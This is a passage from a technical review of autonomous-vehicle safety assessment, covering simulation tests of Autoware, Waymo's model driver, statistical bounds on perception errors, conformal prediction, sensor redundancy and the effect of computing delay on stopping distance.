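The same group later designed a two-part safety test that an outside body could apply without knowing how a car's software works. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried it on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system popular with researchers. In October 2026 the group published a revised account in two parts. One describes the method, and the other, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, reports the results.

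The first part of the test, the Driver Licensing Test of 2025, became the Behavioral Competency Test in 2026. It covers 14 situations, such as another car cutting in. For cut-ins, the group extracted 11,701 real examples from a public dataset and described each by the gap between the cars and their difference in speed. They graded every combination by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with how hard human drivers braked. They discarded the trivial and impossible combinations and sampled the hard ones most densely. The car drives each test case three times and fails the whole situation if it collides even once.

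Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It coped with cars cutting in, a car ahead, a neighbour drifting into its lane, a stopped vehicle blocking part of the lane, pedestrians at a crosswalk and traffic lights. It failed the other eight:

| Situation | Test cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle enters the car's lane | 51 | 71% |
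| Another vehicle turns left | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| The car turns right | 37 | 32% |
| The car merges into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right | 72 | 3% |
| The car turns left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

The test favours hard cases, so these percentages are not crash rates for the road. In the first row, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs. The simulation bypassed perception and gave the software the exact position of every object, so better cameras would not have prevented these collisions.

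The 2026 version also grades how cautiously the car behaves when it does not crash. When another car cut in, Autoware overreacted about 81 percent of the time by braking hard, which can lead to a rear-end crash.

A pass comes with a stated confidence of 95 percent, which depends on the group's assumption that a car that handles one test case will very probably handle similar ones. The harder the case, the narrower the range of cases the group treats as similar. In a 2019 forerunner of these tests, Peng was less sure that automated cars perform so consistently across similar cases. He wanted testers to choose the parameters at random, because developers can tune a car to pass fixed cases and its performance may differ at other values.

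The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. The car drives laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test town, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Simulated drivers make mistakes, such as briefly overlooking a nearby vehicle. At each moment, the software calculates how likely each vehicle around the car is to make a given manoeuvre and how likely that manoeuvre is to cause a crash. It then makes the most threatening vehicle behave dangerously more often. If a driver would naturally cut in 1 time in 10,000 and the test raises this to 1 in 2, a resulting crash counts as 0.0002 of a crash.

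Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. Human drivers in Michigan have about 3 per million miles. Official records omit some minor human crashes, but this could not plausibly explain a thousandfold gap. The 2025 publication gives the same crash rate for Autoware, but it puts the number of passes at six in its abstract and eight in its introduction; the detailed 2026 results show six.

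The laps also exposed faults nobody was looking for. In one roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around a vehicle that edged in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, and the developers fixed the fault after the group reported it. The fault is also evidence against the assumption behind the first test, because a car could pass every neighbouring case and still fail in that one position.

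The method suits a system as weak as Autoware better than one close to human performance. It decides which manoeuvres are dangerous by using a model of a human driver rather than the car under test. The car may have weaknesses that no human shares, and the test will not make the situations that expose them more common. If such a weakness caused one crash per million miles, 3,500 laps would probably miss it, and the estimated crash rate would look precise but be too low. The error would hardly matter for Autoware, whose estimated rate is one crash every 332 miles.

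The group also tested real cars on the track. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed ten test cases at about 20 mph, five with a dummy vehicle turning left and five with a dummy child crossing the road. Liu and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method. Even if the ten cases had been drawn at random, ten passes would only put an upper limit of 26 percent on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. A Lincoln running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles and crashed in several ways, once into a car that ran a red light.

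### Waymo's attentive driver

In some simulated emergencies, no driver could avoid a collision, so a collision alone does not show that a car is unsafe. Waymo therefore runs a simulated human driver, called NIEON, through the same scenarios as its software. NIEON is never impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict. It brakes or swerves after a delay that depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent. The delay is fitted to human responses in real conflicts. Waymo compares the two on collisions and estimated risk of serious injury across groups of scenarios.

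In 2022 Waymo published results for reconstructed fatal crashes in which its car replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 75 percent. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 84 percent with the model and by 93 percent with the software.

This standard is demanding in one respect, since no real person is always attentive. However, if both drivers enter the scenario at the same speed, as in Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash, the comparison tests only their reactions. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat such tests. Liu and colleagues complain that companies disclose little of their test protocols, and partly for that reason want a third party to do the testing.

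### Checking the simulator

Importance sampling reduces the error that comes from having too few runs, but not the error that comes from an inaccurate simulator. If simulated brakes grip too well on wet roads, a billion runs will give a very precise but wrong estimate of safety on real roads.

Critics object that validating the simulator takes real data, which is already in short supply. Suppose engineers stage 300 encounters on a track and neither the real car nor the simulated one crashes. The real tests rule out only crash probabilities above 1 percent, but the simulation is supposed to establish a probability of one in a million, which no affordable track programme can check directly.

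Engineers can check a simulation indirectly by comparing it with real tests on things that occur in every run, such as stopping distance, the moment of first detection and the closest approach to the pedestrian. A few hundred tests are plenty for these comparisons. Op den Camp and de Gelder say that validation must cover the scenario database, the estimates of how parameters vary, the sampling method, the track equipment, and the models of sensors, vehicles and people. They consider track and road tests necessary to validate and complement the virtual ones.

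Simulation works best for physics. A model of braking that is right at 30 and 50 km/h will probably be right at 40. Human behaviour in the last second before a crash is harder to simulate, because recordings of it are rare. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that existing simulations of dangerous events are biased in how people behave, how vehicles move and how often each kind of event occurs. It uses real crash records to guide the simulation.

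The Michigan group also used crash records. Its simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in the real data, and the mix of crash types was similar. But the method adjusts the simulated drivers' mistakes until the crashes match real statistics, so the agreement mainly shows that the adjustment worked. A stronger test would be to predict crash rates in a town whose records were not used in the adjustment. Liu and colleagues had no real data for checking the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times. They name sensor inputs and long-term human behaviour as the two main gaps between simulation and reality.

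Simulation is more convincing as evidence that a car is unsafe than as evidence that it is safe. Engineers can replay a simulated crash, check whether it is realistic, and fix the fault. But a very low simulated crash rate is credible only if every part of the simulator is accurate in the rare conditions where data are scarcest.

### Situations nobody has recorded

The other objection is that a catalogue cannot give a weight to something nobody has seen. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that there may be too many different rare surprises on the road to eliminate by driving until the car fails and then fixing each failure. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* adds that finding enough of these surprises to reach high confidence may cost more than any company can afford, even if the car handles every known hazard.

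Statistics can be used to estimate how common the missing situations are in total, but not to identify them. The estimate uses a method from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 encounters with pedestrians near parked vehicles, and engineers sort them into types. If 120 types occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 120/10,000, or 1.2 percent.

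To see why, we can remove one of the 10,000 recordings at random. Its type is missing from the remaining 9,999 only if that type occurred once, and since 120 recordings are of such types, the probability is 1.2 percent. The next encounter on the road compares to the existing recordings in almost the same way, so the probability that its type is new is also about 1.2 percent.

Engineers can use this estimate to work out how safe the car must be in encounters of unknown types. If the target is one crash per million encounters, a car that never crashes in known types must keep its crash rate in unknown types below one in 12,000 encounters. Engineers can also track how the estimated share of encounters that are of unknown types changes as they collect data. If ten times as much data brings the number of one-off types to 900, the share has fallen only to 0.9 percent, and more driving will not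 solve the problem soon. If the number instead drops to 20, the share is 0.02 percent and the catalogue is nearly complete.

The result depends on how finely the engineers sort situations into types. "Person emerges from behind a vehicle" can be one type, or hundreds if they distinguish vans from buses, children from adults and rain from sunshine. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) showed this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. As they divided the same recordings more finely, the share of situations with fewer than five recorded examples rose, reaching about 95 percent with the finest categories. Merging categories can only lower this figure, so a company could improve its score without collecting any new data. An assessor should insist on categories that are fixed in advance and fine enough that two encounters of the same type pose the same problem for the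 car.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many recordings are needed to be 95 percent sure of having seen every category, including an extra one that makes up a thousandth of traffic. The group used software to sort drone recordings of German motorways into categories. With 64 categories, the estimate was 3,853 recordings, close to the 3,000 that the rule of three gives for the extra category alone. With 128, it was 29,986, because some of the known categories were also very rare. The training set held 9,841 recordings, enough for the first estimate but not the second. The figures are approximate, and the category frequencies differ from those of real traffic because the group balanced its data between lane changes and steady driving.

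Sharing data between companies and countries would help, and Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects that link separate scenario databases. But the Good–Turing estimate, like the rule of three, assumes independent recordings from the roads where the car will drive. Repeated trips down one street produce few one-off types and make the catalogue look more complete than it is. The method also depends on recognising when an encounter is new. If the car's own perception system labels the recordings, it may label a person crouching beside a van as "parked vehicle", and the encounter won't be counted as a new type.

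## What can a finite dataset show about perception?

A good planner cannot make up for perception that fails to recognise a pedestrian. The Michigan simulations did not include perception. Engineers test perception on recordings in which people have marked every pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle, and the supply of such recordings is limited.

Engineers need to know whether the training data cover the roads where the car will drive and, separately, whether the test data would reveal a gap. A network may fail to recognise wheelchair users after training on hundreds of them, or recognise them without having seen any, so developers can only find out by including them in a test. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that training data carry unstated assumptions about the system, while test data carry assumptions about where it will operate.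 If developers split one pool of recordings at random into a training set and a test set, both sets share the same assumptions. For example, if nobody in the fleet drove in snow, neither set contains snow, and a perfect test score is no evidence of how the network performs in it.

### What a perfect test score is worth

Suppose perception detects the pedestrian in time in all of 10,000 independent test encounters. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 3 in 10,000. A single miss would raise the bound to 4.7 in 10,000. If a car meets someone emerging from behind a parked vehicle once every 10,000 miles, as in the earlier example, a system at the 3-in-10,000 bound would miss one such person every 33 million miles. Human drivers kill someone about once every 92 million miles in crashes of all kinds. Many of the system's misses would not be fatal, but a system that detected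 every pedestrian in the test could still be unacceptable.

The bound is also much weaker if the 10,000 results are camera frames rather than encounters. At 20 frames a second, 100 encounters of five seconds each yield 10,000 frames. If whatever decides the outcome, such as a pedestrian's dark coat, stays the same throughout each encounter, those frames amount to 100 trials and the bound is 3 percent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that frames taken less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in about 14 frames, so by this rule 10,000 frames count as roughly 700 trials and the bound is 0.4 percent. Even that bound seems too low, because the pedestrian's coat is the same after 10 metres. *Effective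 Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (Gahtan and Bronstein, 2025) recommends judging any time series by its effective sample size, roughly the number of independent observations it is equivalent to, because a long recording may contain little information.

Wrong labels can hide misses, because people tend to overlook the same small, dark, half-hidden figures that networks miss. If neither the annotator nor the network marks a pedestrian, the test records no error. If annotators overlook half of the pedestrians that perception misses, the bound for a clean record doubles to 6 in 10,000. If they overlook nine in ten, it rises to 30 in 10,000. Careful labelling takes between 5 and 90 minutes per image, according to Gottschalk and colleagues.

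Labelling is even harder for software whose decisions change what happens next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can make the car brake. If the car brakes and nothing bad happens, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to know whether the braking was necessary. Some logs also lack detail, recording that the software failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. The paper's mathematical analysis assumes the labels are correct, and shows that an assessor who uses such a log can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even while trying to be conservative.

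A good overall result can also hide a high miss rate for one group. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 encounters involve a wheelchair user. If the system detects all 50, the upper bound on its miss rate for wheelchair users is about 6 percent. A system that misses about 6 percent of wheelchair users and nobody else has an overall miss rate of only about 3 in 10,000. Testers would need 10,000 encounters with wheelchair users to lower the group's bound to 3 in 10,000, which would take 2 million pedestrian encounters at the same frequency. They can collect the data sooner by seeking out or staging encounters with wheelchair users. If testers examine 20 groups with 50 encounters each and want all 20 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each bound rises to about 11 percent.

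All these figures assume that future driving conditions resemble those in the test. Suppose 1 percent of future encounters take place in heavy snow, which the test did not include. Perception might miss every pedestrian in those encounters, so the overall bound rises from 0.03 percent to about 1.03 percent. Testing another million encounters in summer would hardly lower it.

### Why average accuracy misleads

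A detector gives each object it finds a confidence score, and the car acts only on objects that score above a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) criticise average precision, the usual benchmark figure, because it averages over all thresholds and so does not give the miss rate at the threshold the car uses.

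Even at the right threshold, the miss rate counts all misses equally. Two systems could each miss a pedestrian in 20 of 2,000 frames, an accuracy of 99 percent. One might miss only isolated frames, while the other misses 20 in a row, a full second, just as the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.7 metres during a single missed frame and can still stop well short of the pedestrian if it brakes hard. During a missed second it travels 14 metres, and it then hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h, even if nothing else delays the braking.

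Small measurement errors can matter just as much. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car travelling at 30 metres a second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. An error of 5 metres in the vehicle's position is only about 3 percent of the distance, but it can make a vehicle in the car's own lane appear to be on the roadside. The car has to start braking firmly now if the vehicle is in its lane, but does not have to brake at all if the vehicle is on the roadside. They therefore count two kinds of safety-critical error. A "miss" is a dangerous situation that the system treats as safe, and a "ghost" is a safe one that it treats as dangerous, which can make the car brake for no reason.

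A test on this basis needs whole encounters, a record of how long each error lasted, and a judgement about what the car would have done. Such tests are more useful than frame counts, but a dataset contains fewer encounters than frames, and each encounter takes more work to label.

### Confidence bounds from learning theory

The bounds so far require recordings that the network has not trained on. Learning theory offers a way to draw a guarantee from the training data themselves, which would ease the competition between training and testing for the same recordings. One common type is the PAC-Bayes bound, which *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) describes as a balance between the error on the training data and a penalty for fitting those data too closely. A standard version is:

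true error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. KL measures how far training has moved the network from a starting point that the engineers chose without looking at the data. (Strictly, the bound applies to a network with some randomness in its weights, and both errors are averages over that randomness.)

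With 10,000 examples, no training errors and 95% confidence, the bound is 2 percent even if KL is zero. If KL is 1,000, which is not large for a network with millions of weights, the bound is 22 percent. Sharper versions lower these figures to about 0.08 and 10 percent, but testing on 10,000 held-out encounters without an error would give 0.03 percent. Like an ordinary test, the bound assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as future ones, so consecutive frames or a change of weather invalidate it.

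Confidence bounds from held-out data are more useful when engineers use them to work out how the whole car will behave. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues did this for automatic emergency braking in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), using the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. They divided the car's approach to an obstacle into ranges of distance, estimated the chance of detection in each range from labelled images, and put a confidence interval around each estimate. They also allowed the chance of detection to vary within a range. Software then calculated the lowest probability of safe braking consistent with all the intervals. In the experiments, these calculations did not overstate the car's safety, whereas simpler models did.

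The intervals matter because a detector can score well on a small sample by luck. If it finds the obstacle in 95 of 100 images at some distance, its observed detection rate is 95 percent, but the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 90 percent.

The intervals do not account for causes of error that persist from one image to the next. In a model of this kind, the chance of detection depends on the situation the model describes, such as the distance, and not on whether the detector missed the obstacle in the last image. If the chance of a miss is 10 percent and the misses are unrelated, the detector misses five images in a row once in 100,000 approaches. That rises to one approach in ten if the misses are caused by the obstacle's colour, which is the same in all five images. The guarantee also covers only the simulated conditions that supplied the images, and the intervals would not change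 if real fog or a dirty lens made detection much worse.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to a trained network's output without changing the network. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Sbeyti et al., 2026) applies it to the boxes that a detector draws around objects. The algorithm for one edge of a box runs as follows.

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
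2. For each example, measure the distance in pixels between the predicted edge and the true one.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q. Here α is the accepted rate of failure.
4. For each new object, report the predicted edge plus or minus q.

With 99 examples and an α of 10 percent, q is the 90th smallest error. A new object's error brings the total to 100. If every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely, the new error has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than q. The margin therefore contains the true edge at least 90 percent of the time, however poor the network is.

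Exchangeability is the assumption that every ordering is equally likely. Independent examples from the same roads and weather satisfy it. A set of clear days followed by a foggy night does not, because the last error will probably be among the largest. In theory, the guarantee weakens by at most a measure of how much the new conditions differ from the old, but in practice nobody knows that difference.

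The guarantee is also an average over all objects, so fifty wheelchair users among 10,000 pedestrians could all fall outside their margins without violating it. Engineers can calibrate each group separately, but for a group of n examples α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which is about 2 percent for 50 examples. (The rule of three gave 6 percent for the same group because its bound holds with 95% confidence, while conformal prediction guarantees only an average over possible calibration sets.) Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 examples per class for stable margins, and their own rarer classes had fewer.

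They tested the method on three driving datasets with between 1,589 and 37,189 detected objects, using 100 random splits of each into calibration and evaluation data. With an α of 10 percent for each of a box's four edges, the method guarantees only that the margins will contain the whole true box at least 60 percent of the time. In the tests, they did so 69 to 75 percent of the time. One of the datasets, CODA, consists of unusual road scenes, and they tested it with a detector trained on a different dataset. The guarantee still held, but only because they recalibrated on CODA itself. A car that meets something strange on the road has no labelled sample of it to calibrate on. The margins also apply only to objects the detector has found, so they offer no protection against a pedestrian it misses.

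A related method, conformal risk control, can limit misses. Taylor and colleagues applied it to YOLOv8x, a general-purpose detector, and allowed it to miss 20 percent of objects. They chose the highest confidence threshold τ that satisfied

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 20%

where R(τ) is the average share of objects missed per calibration image. The second term allows for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the next image.

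With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Setting a separate threshold for each night condition brought misses back to 20 percent or less, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. On a smaller set of bad-weather images, a single threshold for all weather missed 25 percent of objects in fog, while separate thresholds kept misses just under 20 percent in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. No threshold could have met a limit much stricter than 20 percent, because the detector never found 11 to 18 percent of the objects at all. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) also found that detection was least stable at night and that pedestrians were among the missed objects.

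A company's perception system, with lidar, radar and far more training data, should do much better than these figures, but the experiment still shows the general problem. Recalibration restores the guarantee in a new condition without improving the detector, and the result is more false alarms.

Distribution shift does not always increase errors. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test in which margins around predicted vehicle paths were calibrated on traffic slower than 5 metres a second, with the aim of containing 90 percent of the true paths. The margins contained 89.7 percent in slow traffic. In fast traffic they contained 99.8 percent, because fast vehicles drive straighter and are easier to predict. But margins calibrated on fast traffic would probably be too narrow for slow traffic.

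When engineers know which conditions a system may face but not how often each will occur, they can calibrate for the worst one. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this approach outside driving, on data from 26 domains. Standard conformal prediction lost its guarantee in some test environments. The worst-case version kept it in all of them, but with far wider margins than necessary. In a car, wide margins mean braking for pedestrians who are well outside its path. The method also can't help with conditions missing from the calibration data.

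### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Separate thresholds for each kind of weather work only if the car can detect the weather it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators did not separate fog from other conditions.

A more general approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to look for any input that differs from the training data. In a typical version, software compares the network's internal response to a new image with its responses to training images and flags the image if the difference exceeds a threshold. Ullrich and colleagues see this as a way to keep checking the assumptions embedded in the training data while the car drives. A run-time monitor, which checks the system during driving, can then trigger a safer mode. Developers can later extend the training data or shrink the ODD.

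Engineers can control how often the software flags familiar images because they have plenty of them. If 1 percent of familiar frames exceed the threshold, a camera that takes 20 frames a second produces a false flag every five seconds on average. To limit false flags to one an hour, the software can flag only one familiar frame in 72,000, which requires a higher threshold that misses more unfamiliar images.

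The share of unfamiliar images that the software fails to flag is much harder to measure. Engineers can keep all snow recordings out of the training data and count how many the software flags, but this gives a detection rate only for snow, and the next unfamiliar condition may be something else. In the earlier example, where 1 percent of encounters were of an untested kind, flagging 90 percent of them would lower the bound from 1.03 percent to 0.13 percent. This calculation is valid only if the 90 percent rate holds for the untested encounters that actually occur.

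An unfamiliar image may be harmless, such as one showing a new billboard unlike anything in the training data. The detector may also miss a pedestrian in an image that looks ordinary, such as one of a child in grey clothes beside a grey van.

Experiments by Taylor and colleagues in 2026 suggest that it is hard to predict misses from an image, although they did not test out-of-distribution detection itself. They tried to choose a better threshold for each image using its pixels, the detector's confidence scores and the detector's internal features. All three attempts failed tests whose criteria they had fixed in advance. On one dataset, they found that 87 to 91 percent of the advantage of choosing each image's threshold in hindsight was due to chance, which leaves little for any such signal to predict. Confidence estimates also became less reliable when the weather changed. In fog, detections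 with an estimated 9 percent chance of being real were real 17 percent of the time.

### Redundant sensors and common causes

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that directly testing perception to a standard well above human driving would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames, and that labelling them would cost more than a trillion euros. Redundancy might greatly reduce both figures, because if the car misses a pedestrian only when its camera and radar both do, neither sensor needs to be nearly perfect.

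Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, built their testing strategy on this idea. Their target is one safety-critical sensing error in a billion hours. They propose three subsystems that rely on different technologies. Each subsystem classifies the situation as dangerous or not, and the system uses the majority result.

The system then misses a dangerous situation only if at least two of the three subsystems miss it. Suppose each has a probability p of such a miss in any hour. If the misses are independent, the chance that a particular pair both miss is p². There are three pairs, so the chance that at least two subsystems miss is at most 3p². By the same reasoning, ghosts add at most another 3p², so the total is at most 6p². The paper allows for some dependence by assuming that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would,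 which makes the bound 6cp².

If c is 1 and p is one in 100,000 hours, the total is 0.6 errors per billion hours, which is within the target. By the rule of three, testers could establish that value of p with 300,000 error-free hours for each subsystem, whereas testing the whole system directly would take 3 billion hours.

The saving depends on c being small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, whereas cameras have the opposite weakness. They expect fog to cause different errors in cameras and lidar, with cameras missing objects and lidar detecting nonexistent ones because of particles in the air.

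This is plausible for most fog, but a rare exception is enough to invalidate the argument. Suppose that one hour in a million brings fog so thick that both the camera and the lidar miss a pedestrian. The two then fail together at least once in a million hours, a thousand times the target rate for the whole system. This fog accounts for only one in ten of each subsystem's errors, so their individual error rates look normal even though c, in the paper's terms, is 10,000. A test of 300,000 hours has a 74 percent chance of never encountering such fog.

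Gottschalk and colleagues express the same problem through the correlation ρ between the errors of two subsystems, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The chance that both fail is approximately ρp + p². With p again at one in 100,000 hours, even a weak correlation outweighs the p² term:

| Correlation between errors | Hours between joint failures of two subsystems |
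|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion |
| 0.001 | 99 million |
| 0.01 | 10 million |
| 0.1 | 1 million |
| 0.6 | 170,000 |

In the most favourable scenario, two independent subsystems would reduce the requirement from 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million. A correlation of 0.01 between the subsystems would raise it to 37 billion.

They then measured the correlation between pairs of neural networks that classified handwritten letters and small photographs. For networks with the same training set, it was 0.71 on letters and about 0.74 on photographs. With separate training sets, it was still about 0.58 on letters and 0.66 on photographs, and using a different network design made almost no difference. The correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45 where the networks were least certain, but their errors coincided almost perfectly where they were most certain. Wrong labels may explain part of this, since two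 good networks will both disagree with a wrong label. Agreement between two confident networks is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if their errors were independent.

These were simple image tasks, and according to the paper, the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically. Giving the networks different views of the same object reduced the correlation more than other measures did, but not enough to achieve the full saving. A company that relies on independence has to provide evidence for it. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving a low enough correlation by testing takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the physics of the sensors.

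### A worst-case argument from component tests

Component tests can support a claim about the whole car without assuming independence. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this for a car that drives at constant speed along a straight road and must stop for stationary objects. As the car approaches an object, its perception system has several chances to detect it before it is too late to brake, and the car hits the object only if all of them fail.

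The paper assumes the worst case, in which a failure in the image at the most reliable distance means that all the other images have failed too. The probability of a collision is then no higher than the probability of a miss in that image, however the failures are related. If the failures were independent, engineers could multiply their probabilities instead.

Suppose road data show fewer than one object per 100 kilometres, and perception tests show that the best image fails for fewer than one object in 1,000. Multiplying these bounds gives fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 collisions per kilometre, or fewer than one per 100,000 kilometres. If each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the result holds with at least 90 percent confidence.

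For a target ten times stricter, the paper calculates the data needed if the true rates of objects and misses are half the permitted rates. The perception test would have an 80 percent chance of success with about 16,000 samples, and the object count would have the same chance with 26,500 kilometres of road data. Both must succeed for the argument to work, and the chance of that is about 64 percent if the two datasets are independent. A direct test at 90 percent confidence would require 2.3 million kilometres without a collision.

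To show that a car is unsafe, the group makes the opposite assumption, that failures are independent, and rejects the car if it would still have too many collisions. With three chances that each fail 10 percent of the time, the probability of hitting an object is 0.1 percent if the failures are independent and 10 percent in the worst case. If the car's target lies between those two figures, engineers can neither approve nor reject it until they learn more about how its errors are related.

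In this deliberately simple example, the objects never move and unnecessary braking does no harm. The perception samples must also contain the same mix of objects as the road, or the two rates cannot be validly combined. Worst-case bounds can become useless over longer chains of events. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) combined error bounds for separate driving scenarios into a bound for a small race car on any track, and found that the combined bound allowed "extremely high error probability".

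In the simple example, the method reduces the amount of driving needed because objects on the road are rare, but it does not reduce the number of perception tests needed to show a very low miss rate. To support a claim of one collision in a billion kilometres, with one object every 100 kilometres, perception would have to fail on the best image for fewer than one object in 10 million. Showing that would take 30 million independent samples without a miss.

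## How does limited on-board computing affect safe driving?

A perception network that finds every pedestrian in a test can still be too slow to drive safely, because the car keeps moving while its computer works. Most tests on recorded images don't limit processing time.

### Delay and stopping distance

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop. Before the brakes act, it travels another vL metres at full speed, where L is the latency:

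stopping distance = v²/2a + vL

The car approaching the van at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If it brakes at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, its braking distance is 13.8 metres. A delay of 150 milliseconds before braking adds 2.1 metres, and half a second adds 7 metres. If the pedestrian steps out 16 metres ahead, the car with the shorter delay stops just in front of her, while the car with the longer delay hits her at about 29 km/h.

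Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, rearrange this formula to find how much time the computer has. To avoid a stationary obstacle at distance d, the delay must be shorter than d/v − v/2a. With the same braking, the limits are:

| Speed | Braking distance | Longest delay, pedestrian 16 m ahead | Longest delay, pedestrian 20 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.0 m | 1.32 s | 1.80 s |
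| 40 km/h | 8.8 m | 0.65 s | 1.01 s |
| 50 km/h | 13.8 m | 0.16 s | 0.45 s |
| 60 km/h | 19.8 m | cannot stop | 0.01 s |

Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h gives the computer almost half a second more to respond to a hazard that appears 16 metres ahead, about three times the whole 150-millisecond delay. A maker can therefore compensate for a slow computer by having the car slow down wherever something might be hidden. This makes trips longer, and the planner has to recognise such places early enough to slow down.

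The 0.16 seconds available at 50 km/h can run out before the computer has done much processing. A camera that takes 20 images a second may not record the pedestrian until 50 milliseconds after she appears. Many systems wait for several detections in a row before braking, so that a single false alarm does not stop the car. If the software requires three, it must wait another 100 milliseconds for the third image. That leaves 10 milliseconds to process the image and apply the brakes, but Sharma and colleagues put the processing time of neural networks at tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

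### Driving on late commands

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, added delays to a simulated car to see when its driving would fail. They used the CARLA simulator and an existing end-to-end network that drives from a single camera. After the network computed a new command, the car kept following the previous one for a fixed time before switching.

The car drove four routes, two in a simulated town where the network had been trained and two in a town new to it. Each route had three levels of traffic, from empty roads to 20 vehicles and about 27 pedestrians. Each version of the network drove every combination of route and traffic once at each delay, for a total of 12 runs per delay.

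With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the four versions completed 92 to 100 percent of their runs, and 0 to 25 percent of runs involved a collision. At 150 milliseconds, collisions rose sharply and completions began to fall. At 200 milliseconds, the car completed at most one run in twelve, and 83 to 100 percent of runs involved a collision.

Twelve runs are too few to show that the shorter delays are safe. A car that completes all 12 could still have a true failure rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. But the drop from at least 11 completed runs to at most one is far too large to be due to chance.

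The extra stopping distance cannot explain such a collapse, because 200 milliseconds adds only 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. Weng and Yun point out that delay also makes a car harder to control. If the car drifts to the left, a late correction keeps steering it to the right after it has returned to the middle of the lane. It then drifts too far right, and the next correction is late as well.

The experiment also changed the command rate along with the delay. With delays of up to 50 milliseconds, the network issued 20 commands a second. From 100 milliseconds, Weng and Yun lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, so at 200 milliseconds the car received five a second. A real computer that works on several images in parallel could have the same delay and still issue 20 commands a second. The network also had no information about the age of its commands, so it could not allow for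 it. The limit of about 150 milliseconds therefore applies to this network in this set-up, and other cars may tolerate more or less delay.

### A better answer or a faster one

Larger networks and sharper images usually make perception more accurate, but they also slow it down. In the type of network that Weng and Yun used, computation grows with the number of pixels. Shrinking an image to three quarters of its width and height leaves 56 percent of the pixels and a similar share of the computation.

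With the timing held constant, the smaller images led to many more red-light violations but hardly changed how often the car crossed lane markings. Lane markings run through much of the image, while a distant traffic light covers only a few pixels. The first visible part of a pedestrian behind a van is also small, so the car would probably detect her later at lower resolution too.

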